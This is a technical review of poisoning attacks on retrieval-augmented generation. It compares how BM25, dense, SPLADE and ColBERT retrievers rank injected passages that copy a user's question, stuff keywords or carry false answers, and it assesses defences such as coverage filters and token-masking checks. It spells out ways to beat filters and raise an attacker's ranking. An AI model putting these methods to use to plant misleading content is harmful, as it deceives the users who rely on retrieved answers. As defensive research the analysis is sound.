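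$$\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{q\in G}\text{BM25}(q,a)=\sum_t p_t\cdot\text{idf}(t)\cdot\frac{(k_1+1)\,f_t}{K+f_t}$$

where p_t is the share of the group's queries that contain the word t, f_t is the word's count in the passage, and K is k1 adjusted for the passage's length. A word's value to the attacker is therefore p_t × idf(t). If half of the queries contain "what", its value is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If one query in 2,700 contains "elm", its value is 9/2,700, or about 0.003. The average strongly favours common question words, although they do little to decide which passage ranks first for any one query.

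Even so, 50 copies of "what" do not give the highest average score under this formula. In a passage of average length, the first copy adds 1.5 to the average score and the fiftieth adds only 0.0015. Replacing that last copy with "elm" would add about 0.003, so the average would go up. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) derives the general rule that, for texts of ordinary length, the expected score is highest when each word's share of the text is proportional to the square root of the product of its frequency in queries and its rarity weight. If that product is a hundredth as large for a word as it is for "what", the word should appear about a tenth as often.

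The search by Zhong and colleagues therefore didn't find the strongest passage for its own objective. They don't explain how the search worked for BM25, which has no learned token vectors for HotFlip to use. A better search would have produced a mixture of many common words and might have scored well above 6.6 on some queries. That passage would probably still have ranked below genuine ones, since half of the 18 points in the Dutch elm example come from "elm" alone, but the 0% result doesn't prove that it would.

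### From many queries to one

Maximizing the average score was also a poor objective for BM25, because a high average doesn't guarantee a place in the top k. Suppose one passage scores 6 on each of 100 queries, and another scores 30 on ten of them and zero on the rest. If a passage needs 18 points to reach the top k, only the second gets there, on ten queries. But a search for the highest average would choose the first, which averages 6 while the second averages 3.

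This matters less for a dense model, where a passage that moves closer to one query usually also moves closer to similar ones. Grouping the queries by Contriever's vectors made the problem worse for the BM25 attack because it put questions on related subjects together, whether or not they used the same words. The four biology questions, for example, have no subject word in common. An attacker who grouped queries by the rare words they share would give each BM25 passage a better target.

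Questions in Natural Questions average nine words, according to Li and colleagues, so such an attacker could fit roughly five complete questions in a 50-word passage. If three rare words per question were enough, the passage could cover 16 questions. Those 16 questions are 0.5% of the 3,452 test queries, whereas a single optimized passage reached 84.2% of them under Contriever. Fifty passages could hold the rare words of 800 questions, or 23% of the test set.

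Five hundred passages would have room for 8,000 questions, so space would no longer limit the attacker. BM25's only protection would be that the attacker does not know which rare words future queries will contain. The count favors the attacker, because genuine passages may repeat those words and score higher.

An attacker who knows the query doesn't face this problem, and the cap on repetition then helps the attacker because it also limits genuine passages. For the words "dutch", "elm" and "disease", no passage can score more than 18 × 2.2 = 39.6. A 50-word passage scores about 36 if half of it repeats those three words and the other half is a message. A genuine passage can score higher only by using the same words very densely.

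Later results in *RAGuard* (2026) fit this explanation. A language model rewrote documents to change their meaning while keeping most of the original keywords. The rewriting added no query words, so it did little to raise the documents' BM25 scores. On Natural Questions, the attack success rate against BM25 was 0% at poisoning ratios of 5% to 20% and 1.1% at 30%, compared with 2.9% to 10.1% for dense retrievers without adversarial training. The difference is uncertain because each condition had only 33 to 190 queries open to attack, and the 1.1% rate amounts to one or two of them.

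Attackers who do aim for shared words get better results. Thornton (2026) found in *Semantic Chameleon* that passages optimized only for vector similarity stopped working once BM25 contributed to the ranking, but some attacks succeeded again when the attacker also optimized for word overlap. Shared words may also explain why BM25 did worst against Pereira and colleagues' passages, which opened with the user's question.

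## Testing lexical and dense retrieval with keyword-stuffed passages

Keyword stuffing is an old way to raise a web page's rank by filling it with words that people search for. *Illusions of Relevance* (2025), which tests injected text on modern retrievers, cites research on the practice from as early as 2005. Keyword stuffing can also fool language models. In *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (2025), GPT-4 labelled passages of random words as relevant more often when they contained the query or its words.

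For an attack on a RAG system, the simplest form of keyword stuffing is to copy the user's whole question into a passage.

### A copied question with a false answer

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that makes a language model give a wrong answer chosen by the attacker. The attacker picks a question and a wrong answer, such as "Tim Cook" for "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?", and has GPT-4 write a text of about 30 words supporting that answer. The attacker then gives the text to a language model as its only context. If the model doesn't produce the wrong answer, the attacker asks GPT-4 for a new text. On average, one to three attempts were enough. In the black-box version, the attacker knows nothing about the retriever and puts the question in front of the false text.

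The team attacked 100 questions from each of three datasets, injecting five passages per question and retrieving the top five (k = 5). The collections held between 2.7 and 8.8 million passages. Contriever retrieved the passages using inner-product scoring, and Google's PaLM 2 wrote the answers. Because the number of injected passages equals k, the paper's F1 score is the average share of retrieved passages that were injected. The table gives this share, followed by the answer success rate.

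| Injected text | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 100%, 3% | 100%, 6% | 100%, 2% |
| False text only | 48%, 69% | 99%, 100% | 36%, 57% |
| Question and false text | 96%, 97% | 100%, 99% | 89%, 91% |

Passages containing only the question filled every retrieved place but almost never led to the attacker's answer, because they didn't contain it. On Natural Questions and MS MARCO, adding the question to the false text at least doubled that text's share of the retrieved places. On HotpotQA, the false text was retrieved often without the question, perhaps because HotpotQA questions name many details that any text answering them will mention.

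Access to the retriever's gradients added little. Optimizing the opening words with HotFlip instead of copying the question raised the share of places from 96% to 100% on Natural Questions and from 89% to 94% on MS MARCO. Answer success did not improve consistently, and each passage took about 26 seconds to optimize.

The copied question also worked against ANCE, which had largely withstood the many-query attack. With five passages written for each Natural Questions query, injected text took 96% of the top five places. Switching Contriever from the inner product to cosine similarity left the share at 96% on Natural Questions. A copied question's vector already points in the query's direction, so the attack does not depend on a long vector.

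A larger collection did not protect these questions either. When Zou and colleagues repeated the attack on 21 million Wikipedia passages, injected passages still took 95% of the places for the Natural Questions set. The injected passages affected retrieval for only 0.3% of 1,000 other questions.

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, reran the black-box attack with cosine scoring and GPT-4o-mini as the language model. Injected passages again took 96% of the retrieved places on Natural Questions, but the answer success rate was 62% instead of 97%, a gap they attribute mainly to the language model. The retrieval result therefore seems reliable, but the answer result depends on a model that is no longer available.

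The researchers also expanded each collection with more passages that contained the correct answer. On Natural Questions, the injected share of the top five fell to 48% with a medium number of extra passages and to 19% with a large number. Answer success fell to 11% and 3%, respectively. In the original collection, only one retrieved passage contained the correct answer for most questions, so the injected passages had weak competition for the other four places.

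A share of 19% means that queries returned an average of 0.95 injected passages each. The percentage of queries that returned at least one could be anywhere from 19%, if the injected passages came five to a query, to 95%, if no query returned more than one.

### The BM25 score of a copied question

Zou and colleagues tested only dense retrievers, but their printed example can be used to calculate BM25 scores. With the question in front, the injected passage about Tim Cook has 47 words and contains "OpenAI" three times and "CEO" twice. If k1 is 1.2, b is 0.75 and the average passage length is 100 words, "OpenAI" scores 1.77 times its rarity weight and "CEO" scores 1.62 times. In a genuine passage of average length that contains each word once, both score exactly their rarity weight. To match the injected passage, the genuine one would have to contain "OpenAI" five times and "CEO" four times.

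Without the copied question at the start, the two words would still score 1.65 and 1.32 times their weight, because the false text is short and on topic. The question, which takes the attacker no effort to write, adds the rest of their score and guarantees that the passage contains every word of the query.

The attack becomes weaker when one passage has to serve several queries. Suppose that every query has ten different words and that no two queries share any. An attacker who copies n queries into one passage needs 10n words, and each query word appears once. BM25 then multiplies each word's weight by

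$$\frac{2.2}{1.2\left(0.25+0.75\cdot\frac{10n}{100}\right)+1}=\frac{2.2}{1.3+0.09\,n}$$

| Passage length | Queries covered | Factor per query word | Score for one query, if each word weighs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 words | 1 | 1.58 | 15.8 |
| 50 words | 5 | 1.26 | 12.6 |
| 200 words | 20 | 0.71 | 7.1 |

A score of 7.1 beats a genuine passage of average length that contains six of the ten query words once each, which scores 6, but not one that contains eight, which scores 8. The attacker could cover up to 26 queries per passage and still beat the genuine passage with six query words, but only up to 16 to beat the one with eight. These attack passages contain only queries, and adding a message would take up space. In a passage with one ten-word question followed by a 30-word false text, each question word has a factor of 1.33, before counting any repeats in the false text.

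An attacker with 200 words to publish would do better to split them into twenty ten-word passages, each of which would score more than twice as high as the combined passage. Combining queries only makes sense if the number of passages is limited, for instance because each needs its own account or web page. Even then, the operator may accidentally undo the dilution by splitting the 200-word page into two 100-word passages when indexing it, which raises the factor from 0.71 to 1, provided that no query is cut in half.

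Dilution is probably steeper under cosine scoring than under BM25. The ceiling on a passage's average cosine with n queries, worked out earlier for gradient-optimized passages, also applies to copied ones. For questions on unrelated subjects, with an average cosine of 0.04 between them, the ceiling falls from 1 for one query to 0.48 for five and 0.30 for twenty, a drop of 70% compared with 55% for the BM25 factor. Keyword stuffing therefore takes little effort per query under either method, but an attacker needs roughly as many passages as there are groups of similar queries to reach.

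### BM25 and a dense model on the same copies

Sung and colleagues tested lexical and dense retrievers with passages that copied the query. They used 300 queries on SciFact, which has 5,183 documents, and 323 on NFCorpus, which has 3,633. For each query, they added five passages to the clean collection, searched, and removed them before the next query. Each passage consisted of the query and a payload, which was an instruction from BIPIA, a benchmark of attacks that hide instructions in text.

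The tests measured ranking quality with nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives relevant documents in the top ten less credit the lower they rank. A relevant document in sixth place gets 0.36 times the credit of one in first place. The retrievers included latent semantic analysis (LSA), an older method that derives vectors from word co-occurrence, and BGE-small, a pretrained dense model with 33 million parameters that uses cosine scoring.

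| Retriever | SciFact quality, clean → attacked | SciFact retrieval success | NFCorpus quality, clean → attacked | NFCorpus retrieval success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.662 → 0.255 | 100% | 0.308 → 0.181 | 87.6% |
| LSA | 0.295 → 0.119 | 100% | 0.221 → 0.131 | 82.4% |
| BGE-small | 0.713 → 0.271 | 100% | 0.345 → 0.205 | 98.8% |

Injecting keyword-stuffed passages reduced ranking quality on SciFact by 61% for BM25 and 62% for BGE-small. On NFCorpus, both lost 41%, and the injected passages reached the top ten more often under BGE-small than under BM25. Replacing BM25 with BGE-small would therefore have given no protection against passages that copy queries.

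The loss on SciFact seems to occur because the five injected passages rank at the top and push every other document down five places. All five were in BM25's top ten for every query. The share of queries with at least one relevant document in the top ten fell only from 80% to 74%, so most of the relevant documents were still there, but lower in the ranking. A system that passes ten documents to its language model would usually include relevant evidence along with the injected passages, but one that passes five would often include only injected passages.

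The payload had almost no effect on BM25. Removing it left ranking quality unchanged on SciFact and changed it by 0.004 on NFCorpus, because BM25 counts words outside the query only toward passage length. For BGE-small on NFCorpus, the payload weakened the attack. Bare copies of the query cut quality to 0.137 and reached the top ten every time, while copies with a payload cut it to 0.205. NFCorpus queries are so short that the payload, an unrelated instruction, probably makes up most of the text the encoder embeds. On SciFact, where queries are longer, the payload made no real difference to BGE-small.

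BM25's 87.6% on NFCorpus may seem low for passages that contain the whole query. One possible reason is that a single copy of a short query isn't repetitive enough. With k1 at 1.2 and b at 0.75, a word that occurs once scores at most 2.2/1.3 = 1.69 times its weight, however short the passage. A word that occurs four times in a genuine passage of average length scores the same, and medical abstracts about one disease may easily name it five times. An attacker could respond by repeating the query. Five copies of a two-word query make a ten-word passage. If passages in the collection average 100 words, each query word in that passage scores 2.04 times its weight, and a genuine passage of average length would need 16 occurrences of the word to score higher.

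### The effect of frozen statistics

Another possible reason is that Sung and colleagues took BM25's vocabulary, rarity weights and average passage length from the clean collection and kept them fixed when they added passages. This isolates the effect of the new documents, but a live search engine would normally include the injected passages in these statistics.

The difference is small for rarity weights. A word that occurs in three of SciFact's 5,183 documents has a weight of ln(5183/3) = 7.5. Injecting five copies of a passage that contains the word would reduce its weight to ln(5188/8) = 6.5. This reduction applies equally to every passage, so an injected passage that scores higher than a genuine one on each query word still ranks above it.

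A frozen vocabulary could matter more. If a query word doesn't occur in the clean collection, the frozen index has no entry for it, so copying that word into a passage adds nothing to the passage's score. A live index would add the word, and at first only the injected passages would contain it.

A second experiment gives some evidence that this happened. Sung and colleagues put the passages for all queries into the collection together, so that injected text made up 31% of NFCorpus. BM25's retrieval success rate, counting only passages written for each query, rose from 87.6% to 97.2%. It should not have risen if the statistics were unchanged, because extra passages can only push a query's own passages down. Sung and colleagues mention clean statistics for the control conditions of this experiment, so the main runs may have used recomputed ones. If so, 87.6% understates BM25's exposure in a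 live index.

On SciFact, where the injected passages for all queries made up 22% of the collection, BM25's ranking quality fell further, to 0.188. The average top ten held 6.2 injected passages, but only five had been written for each query, so some came from attacks on other queries. A measure that counts only the passages written for a given query misses this interference.

### When the attacker knows only part of the query

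Few attackers can predict a user's exact wording, so Sung and colleagues tested passages containing two or four words chosen at random from the query, instead of the full query, again followed by a payload. They report these results for a hybrid of BM25 and LSA, not for BM25 alone.

| Queries | Usable words per query | Success with two words | Success with four words |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFCorpus, all 323 | 2.5 | 84.8% | 90.1% |
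| SciFact, all 300 | 8.3 | 50.7% | 94.0% |
| SciFact, 162 long queries | 10.6 | 39.5% | 89.5% |

NFCorpus is a poor test of an attacker with partial knowledge of the query, because two words already covered every usable word in 57.6% of its queries. The 162 long SciFact queries are a better test because each has at least eight usable words. An attacker who knew two random words from each of these queries, a fifth of the usable words, still reached the top ten for 39.5% of the queries. Knowing four words, or about 40%, worked nearly as well as knowing the full query.

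The BM25 formula helps to explain why an attacker who knows only a few of the query's words can succeed. Suppose again that ten query words have equal weights. A very short passage containing two of them can score up to 3.4. That is enough to beat a genuine passage of average length with three query words, which scores 3, but not one with four, which scores 4. The attacker needs to beat only the tenth-best genuine passage, which in a collection of about 5,000 documents may well contain no more than three of the query's words.

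An attacker could also guess which words matter. Someone who wants to mislead people asking about a certain drug knows that the queries will name it, and the name is likely to be the rarest word in each query. Testing with random words therefore probably underestimates such an attacker. However, both collections are tiny compared with those used in web search, where many more genuine passages would compete for tenth place.

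### How BM25 came last in a comparison of three retrievers

Pereira and colleagues compared BM25 with a dense BGE model and with graph-based retrieval, which follows links between related documents instead of ranking by similarity alone. They wrote injected passages for 100 pairs of similar questions from HotpotQA and MS MARCO and ran all 432 combinations of their settings. They then used a regression to estimate how much each setting changed the results on average. The table shows the estimates relative to BM25.

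| Measure | BGE | Graph-based retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval success rate | −4.0 points | −17.0 points |
| Answer success rate | −7.3 points | −14.3 points |
| Correct answers | +9.8 points | +6.5 points |
| Score margin | −0.402 | −0.317 |

The gap between BM25 and BGE at the retrieval stage is only four points. Raising k from 2 to 3 had a similar effect (4.2 points), and raising it to 5 had more than twice that effect (9.2 points). Graph-based retrieval had a clearer advantage.

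These averages also hide a large difference between the two datasets. On HotpotQA, the injected passages reached the top results under all three retrievers almost every time at the larger values of k. Switching away from BM25 helped mainly on MS MARCO. For answer success, the strongest interaction in the regression was between dataset and retriever, so a retriever's average is a poor guide to how it will do on a new collection.

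The 432 configurations make the evidence look broader than it is. They all used the same questions, and each retrieval setting appears twice, once for each language model. The four combinations of chunk size and overlap made hardly any difference, possibly because an injected paragraph fits into a single chunk at either size. That leaves 54 meaningfully different retrieval settings. Adding more questions would have made the four-point gap more convincing than adding more settings did.

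Pereira and colleagues put the question into each injected passage to ensure word overlap, which directly raises its BM25 score, and they limit their conclusion to the attack they tested. A dense model also gives a copied question a high score, as the results for BGE-small and Contriever show, but it may score a genuine passage just as highly when that passage answers the question in other words. BM25 can't do that, so genuine passages may have been less likely to outrank injected ones under BM25. The higher rate of correct answers under BGE is consistent with this explanation. But every configuration contained injected passages, so the regression can't show how much better BGE would have been on clean data.

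The score margin, which is the score of the best injected passage minus the score of the best clean one, is the hardest of the four measures to interpret. In the Hamlet example, the margin was 21.3 − 6.91 = 14.4 under BM25 and 0.80 − 0.96 = −0.16 under cosine scoring. BM25 scores have no common upper limit, whereas a cosine can't exceed 1, so subtracting one retriever's margin from the other's doesn't give a meaningful result.

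Pereira and colleagues don't say whether they normalized the scores. The estimates of −0.402 and −0.317 are small for raw BM25 margins, so they may have done so, but the method would matter. If they had scaled each list of results to run from 0 to 1, the margin would always be 1 or −1 with a k of 2 and one injected passage in the list. The margin is still useful for comparing settings within one retriever, but it is safer to compare its sign across retrievers, because a positive margin means an injected passage outranked every clean one, whatever the units.

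*Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026) found the opposite pattern, with attacks tending to work better under dense retrieval than under BM25 (combined one-sided p = 0.003). It tested both retrievers on the same 55 queries, with seven attacks at two starting positions each. Nearly all of the difference came from one attack, CORE-reasoning, whose documents ranked about 2.2 places higher under dense retrieval and reached the top five about 20 percentage points more often. The combined p-value is also too low if the method treated the fourteen tests as independent, since they shared their queries.

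BM25 and dense retrieval are both highly vulnerable to passages that copy the question. Which one is more vulnerable, and by how much, varies with the collection and the wording of the attack, so neither comparison shows that one is more robust in general.

### Rejecting passages that match too well

A copied query contains all the query's words, which suggests a simple filter. Sung and colleagues measured how much of a query's total rarity weight a passage covers:

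$$C(q,d)=\frac{\sum_{t\in q\cap d}\text{idf}(t)}{\sum_{t\in q}\text{idf}(t)}$$

A passage that contains every query word has a coverage of 1. The filter rejects any passage whose coverage is at or above a threshold and moves down the list of 50 candidates until it has ten that pass. With a threshold of 0.95, it removed all the full-query copies from the hybrid retriever's top ten on both collections.

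The filter reduced ranking quality more when queries were short. Without an attack, quality fell from 0.465 to 0.440 on SciFact, but it fell by half on NFCorpus, from 0.267 to 0.134, and a few percent of NFCorpus queries returned fewer than ten results. Few genuine documents contain every word of an eight-word query, but the best documents for a two-word query usually contain both words, so the filter removes them. For a one-word query, it removes every document that contains the word.

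The filter is also easy to avoid. If ten query words have equal weights, an attacker can leave one out and pass with a coverage of 0.9, losing a tenth of the BM25 score. At the 0.95 threshold, passages with four query words still reached the top ten for 78.0% of SciFact queries and 22.3% of NFCorpus queries. A threshold of 0.40 cut this to 5.3% and 0.3%, but ranking quality on clean data fell to 0.082 and 0.065. No single threshold worked on both collections. An operator might apply the filter only to long queries, where it does little harm, but would still need another defence against partial copies.

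Zou and colleagues tried to weaken the match between the question and the injected passages by having GPT-4 rephrase the user's question before the search. "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" might become "Who holds the position of Chief Executive Officer at OpenAI?" With Contriever as the retriever, the injected passages' share of the top five results fell from 96% to 83% on Natural Questions and from 89% to 70% on MS MARCO, but stayed at 100% on HotpotQA. The attack's answer success rate fell by 6 to 12 points. In the rerun by Zhang and colleagues, that rate was 62% on Natural Questions with rephrasing.

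A dense model is trained to treat rephrased questions alike, so rephrasing should have a modest effect. It might weaken the attack more with BM25, which would lose the match on "CEO" in this example. But it would also lower the scores of genuine passages that use the abbreviation, and neither team tested rephrasing with BM25.

Perplexity filters, which look for odd text, did not separate the injected passages from clean ones in Zou and colleagues' test, because each injected passage combined the question, in ordinary language, with text written by GPT-4. Removing exact duplicates also had no effect, because the five false texts for each question were worded differently.

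The five passages do resemble one another, however, and a diversity reranker is meant to deal with that. Sung and colleagues used maximal marginal relevance, which picks results one at a time and gives each remaining candidate the score

$$0.7\cdot\text{relevance}(d)-0.3\cdot\max_{d'\in S}\text{similarity}(d,d')$$

where S is the set of results already chosen. A near-copy of an earlier result loses points, so genuine documents can move up. On SciFact, ranking quality under attack improved from 0.183 to 0.234. The retrieval success rate stayed at 100% there and at 91.0% on NFCorpus. The method always picks the most relevant candidate first, before there is anything to compare it with, and when a passage copies the question, that candidate is likely to be the attacker's.

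## Learned sparse and multi-vector retrievers

Learned sparse and multi-vector retrievers lie between BM25 and single-vector dense models in design. SPLADE matches vocabulary words with learned weights, and ColBERT compares learned vectors token by token. Sung and colleagues found that copying the question into a passage works against both BM25 and single-vector dense models. The gradient-optimized passages of 2023 worked only against the dense models.

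Several teams have tested ColBERT or its successor with injected passages, but searches of recent preprints found no such test of SPLADE or any other learned sparse retriever. Any judgement of SPLADE's resistance to injection is therefore an inference from its scoring formula, and an experiment could overturn it. Tests with typos or unfamiliar subjects don't measure this resistance, because neither is chosen to push a passage up the ranking.

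### SPLADE on three words

One SPLADE variant sets a word's weight by damping the largest raw score the word gets in the text. With a vocabulary of only "hamlet", "wrote" and "author", the query "who wrote Hamlet" might get weights of 2 for "hamlet", 1 for "wrote" and 0.5 for "author", which the query doesn't contain.

The example has three competing passages: a genuine one that identifies Shakespeare as the author of Hamlet; an injected one, "Who wrote Hamlet? Marlowe wrote Hamlet"; and an injected paraphrase, "Marlowe penned the tragedy of the Danish prince". The raw numbers in the table are invented, and the weights are calculated from them.

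| Word | Query weight | Genuine passage | Copied question | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "hamlet" | 2.0 | 6 → 1.95 | 7 → 2.08 | 3 → 1.39 |
| "wrote" | 1.0 | 1 → 0.69 | 6 → 1.95 | 2 → 1.10 |
| "author" | 0.5 | 4 → 1.61 | 2 → 1.10 | 2 → 1.10 |
| Score | | 5.39 | 6.65 | 4.42 |

The copied question still scores 23% higher than the genuine passage, but under BM25 it scored three times as high. The genuine passage now gets credit for "wrote" without containing the word. If real weights are similar, SPLADE reduces a copied question's lead without removing it.

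The paraphrase shares no word with the query, so its BM25 score is zero. Under SPLADE it scores 4.42, and the attacker can compute how to improve it. The score rises with each raw number h at the rate

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial h_j}=\frac{w^q_j}{1+h_j}$$

where w^q_j is the query's weight for word j. For the paraphrase this rate is 0.50 for "hamlet", 0.33 for "wrote" and 0.17 for "author", so a gradient search would look first for tokens that support "hamlet". Raising that raw number from 3 to 7 brings the score to 5.81, above the genuine passage. The rate for "hamlet" has then dropped to 0.25, and "wrote" becomes the better target. As with BM25's saturation, the damping favours covering more words over pushing one word further.

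### Which of BM25's barriers remain

SPLADE still presents one barrier to attackers, because a passage scores zero unless it has positive weight on at least one word that also has weight in the query. Text that pulls a dense vector in roughly the right direction adds nothing to a passage's SPLADE score if none of it adds weight to the query's words or their expansions.

The barrier is lower than under BM25, though. The four biology questions that Zhong and colleagues printed share no subject word, but SPLADE might give all of them some weight on "cell" or "biology". A passage with high weights on those words would then score higher for all four questions. Genuine biology passages would also score higher, so it's hard to say how many would still outrank it.

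SPLADE also removes the protection that came from indexing whole words. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, it assigns weights across the whole vocabulary of a language model such as BERT, which includes word fragments. Fragments like "cular", which match nothing in a standard BM25 index, can therefore add to a passage's score directly and also raise the weights of related words.

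The sparsity penalty doesn't restrain an attacker much, because it is applied only during training, on ordinary texts, and isn't part of the score at search time. According to the guide, training also pushes queries to be sparser than documents, so a passage can give weight to more words than a query can. BM25 lowers the score of a long passage that covers many words, but SPLADE's inner product doesn't. A gradient search might therefore find strings with unusually many large weights, much as HotFlip found strings whose Contriever vectors had very large norms. An operator could watch for this by comparing each new passage's total weight with the highest total among trusted passages.

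ReLU slightly hinders gradient-based attacks. If a word's raw scores before ReLU are all negative, its weight and gradient are both zero, so the gradient can't guide the search toward tokens that would raise the weight. An attacker with the model's parameters can optimize the raw score instead, because it still changes with the text.

Repetition helps the attacker mainly in the first version of SPLADE, which has no equivalent of BM25's cap. Fifty positions with a raw value of 6 for "hamlet" would add up to a weight of 97 in that version. The weight would be 1.95 in the variant that *Semantic Search for Information Retrieval* calls SPLADE-max, which takes the maximum over positions.

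SPLADE should be easier to attack across many queries than BM25, but the formula doesn't show whether success rates would approach those on Contriever.

### Why gradients work poorly on ColBERT

ColBERT scores a passage by summing the best match for each of up to 32 query vectors. If an injected passage scores 20 and a new token raises one query vector's best match from 0.5 to 0.9, the score rises to 20.4, a gain of 2%. If every query vector already has a better match elsewhere in the passage, the new token can affect the score only by changing the context of its neighbours. HotFlip therefore has fewer small gains to accumulate than it does on a single-vector model.

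An attack on ColBERT also lacks two other advantages of the attack on Contriever. All of ColBERT's token vectors have length one, so the attacker can't gain by making them longer. The attacker also can't replace a group of queries with their mean vector, because the best-matching token differs from query to query.

Zhong and colleagues attacked the original ColBERT, trained on MS MARCO, with passages optimized on Natural Questions. The table shows the share of test queries with an injected passage in the top 20.

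| Passage length | 1 passage | 10 passages | 50 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 0.1% | 3.0% | 11.5% |
| 250 tokens | 0.1% | 8.5% | 20.1% |

Contriever-ms, also trained on MS MARCO, returned injected passages for most queries when the attacker added 50 short passages. But DPR-nq, which stores a single vector per passage, resisted the attack about as well as ColBERT, so a model can resist it without storing a vector for each token.

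Zhong and colleagues attribute the effect of length to the many vectors in the score, which make the score less sensitive to any single token. Length also helps because, if the existing token vectors stay the same, adding a token can never lower a maximum, so the longer passage scores at least as high. On Contriever-ms, lengthening the passage from 20 to 100 tokens brought no gain.

The advantage of long passages disappears when the total amount of text is fixed. With 2,500 tokens in total, fifty passages of 50 tokens did slightly better than ten passages of 250 tokens (11.5% against 8.5%). However, the long passages may have been less fully optimized. The attack used 5,000 replacement steps per passage in the main experiments. If it did so here too, each token had an average of 20 chances to change in a long passage and 100 in a short one.

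A weak search for adversarial text could explain part of ColBERT's resistance. GASLITE succeeded on several single-vector models that had held up well against HotFlip, and a stronger search might also succeed against ColBERT. Results from image search also suggest this. *Document Screenshot Retrievers are Vulnerable to Pixel Poisoning Attacks* (Zhuang, Khramtsova and colleagues, 2025) attacked DSE, which represents each page image with one vector, and ColPali, which scores page images in the style of ColBERT. An attacker can adjust pixels gradually along the gradient, whereas changing text requires jumping from one token to another.

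One altered screenshot reached the top ten for 41.9% of unseen queries on DSE and 26.4% on ColPali. Even ColPali's lower figure is far above the 0.1% for one text passage on ColBERT. The models and data differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that much of ColBERT's protection comes from the difficulty of searching over tokens and only part from summing maximum similarities.

### Tests on ColBERTv2

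ColBERTv2 has a smaller index than the original ColBERT and retrieves better. *Cross-Dialect Information Retrieval* (2024) explains that ColBERT can search a whole collection or rerank candidates from another method. Researchers have tested ColBERTv2 in both roles, mostly with query-targeted attacks.

In *SilentRetrieval*, Qian (2026) wrote one passage for each of 3,452 Natural Questions queries and injected these passages into a collection of 361,000. The attack takes the top-ranked passage for each query and replaces some of its words to raise its similarity to the query under Contriever, while keeping the text fluent. A language model then adds a sentence with the false answer. Qian tested the same passages, unchanged, on other retrievers.

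| Retriever | Retrieval success, top ten | Answer success |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.6% | 57.5% |
| DPR | 72.8% | 44.1% |
| BGE-base | 67.3% | 40.6% |
| OpenAI ada-002 | 64.7% | 39.8% |
| ColBERTv2 | 61.4% | 37.2% |
| Cohere embed-v3 | 57.2% | 34.6% |

Qian describes ColBERTv2's design as more resilient, but Cohere's embedding model did slightly better, by four points. The result is more useful as a sign that attacks can transfer between retrievers. Gibberish passages almost never transferred, but the passages tested here start as relevant text and remain readable, so another retriever is more likely to rank them high.

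The attack may have been badly suited to ColBERTv2. On Contriever, adding the false sentence to the original passage without replacing any words gave only 38.2% success, because the sentence changed the passage's single vector. ColBERTv2 compares the query with individual passage tokens, so the extra sentence can have little effect on the score. Replacing words to suit Contriever might have removed some of the tokens that matched the query. Testing ColBERTv2 on the original passage plus the false sentence would show whether the simpler attack works better on it.

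Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, used ColBERTv2 to rerank BM25's top 1,000 candidates from 21 million Wikipedia passages. For each of 2,982 questions, a language model wrote six passages of about 100 words that supported the same false answer in different wording. On average, four of the six reached the top ten, and every question had at least one there. In a second pipeline, with E5 and a cross-encoder, an average of 3.75 reached the top ten, and 91.9% of questions had at least one there.

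Lee and Kim put the six passages straight into the candidate list, so neither BM25 nor E5 had to retrieve them. The test shows how ColBERTv2 ranks false passages already in the list, and a full search might return fewer of them. The average count for ColBERTv2 is exactly 4.000, and the share of questions with a passage supporting the right answer is 90.2% in both pipelines. These numbers are suspiciously neat, and some fixed rule in the pipeline may have influenced them.

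The difference in exposure hardly affected the answers. With ColBERTv2, five language models gave the attacker's answer to between 14.8% and 19.2% of questions, up from about 1% without injected passages. With the other pipeline, the range was 14.6% to 21.7%.

*Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested a defence on ColBERTv2. The defence computes how strongly each token in a retrieved document affects the similarity score and selects up to ten of the most influential. It then hides these tokens one at a time and uses BERT to estimate the probability of the original token. It discards the document if the average probability of the five least probable tokens is below a tenth of the usual value for relevant documents.

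On 200 Natural Questions queries, GMTP removed 95.7% of the injected passages that ColBERTv2 retrieved under a HotFlip version of PoisonedRAG, and all of them under two attacks triggered by the word "iPhone". These percentages exclude injected passages that ColBERTv2 didn't retrieve, so they don't show how often the attacks would have succeeded without the defence. Ranking quality was 0.491 without an attack and between 0.452 and 0.461 with one.

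The defence needs only the gradients of the similarity score, so it should also run on SPLADE. Kim and colleagues expect it to perform poorly against unoptimized false text, which would include passages like Lee and Kim's.

### A copied question with a long message

The use of maxima could become a weakness when the attacker knows the question. In a single-vector model, the attacker's message dilutes the copied question. As a rough model, suppose that the passage vector is the average of its parts, weighted by length, and that the message is four times as long as the question and unrelated to it. If the question alone has a cosine of 1 with the query, the whole passage has

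$$\frac{0.2}{\sqrt{0.2^2+0.8^2}}=0.24$$

Real models usually give unrelated texts a cosine similarity above zero, but experiments still show that unrelated text strongly dilutes an inserted query. *Illusions of Relevance* put queries at the start of random passages and ranked these passages against the MS MARCO collection. With BGE-base, a passage reached the top five in 1.6% of cases with one copy of the query, 28.5% with two and 42.9% with three.

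ColBERT scores each query token by its best match in the passage, so a message added after a copy of the question can lower the score only by changing the contextual embeddings of the copied tokens. Second and third copies would add little for the same reason. SPLADE-max also takes a maximum over positions, so a message should do little harm to the weights of the copied words. Both retrievers could therefore be more exposed than a single-vector model to one copy of the question followed by a long message, even if they resist many-query attacks better.

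*Illusions of Relevance* tested five single-vector models but not SPLADE or ColBERT, so this remains a prediction. A simple test would be to put one copy of the question in front of messages of increasing length and measure how quickly each retriever's success rate falls.

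## Combining BM25 and dense scores

The gradient-optimized passages of 2023 ranked high under Contriever but not at all under BM25. If a search system merges the two rankings, the merging rule determines whether an injected passage has to do well in both.

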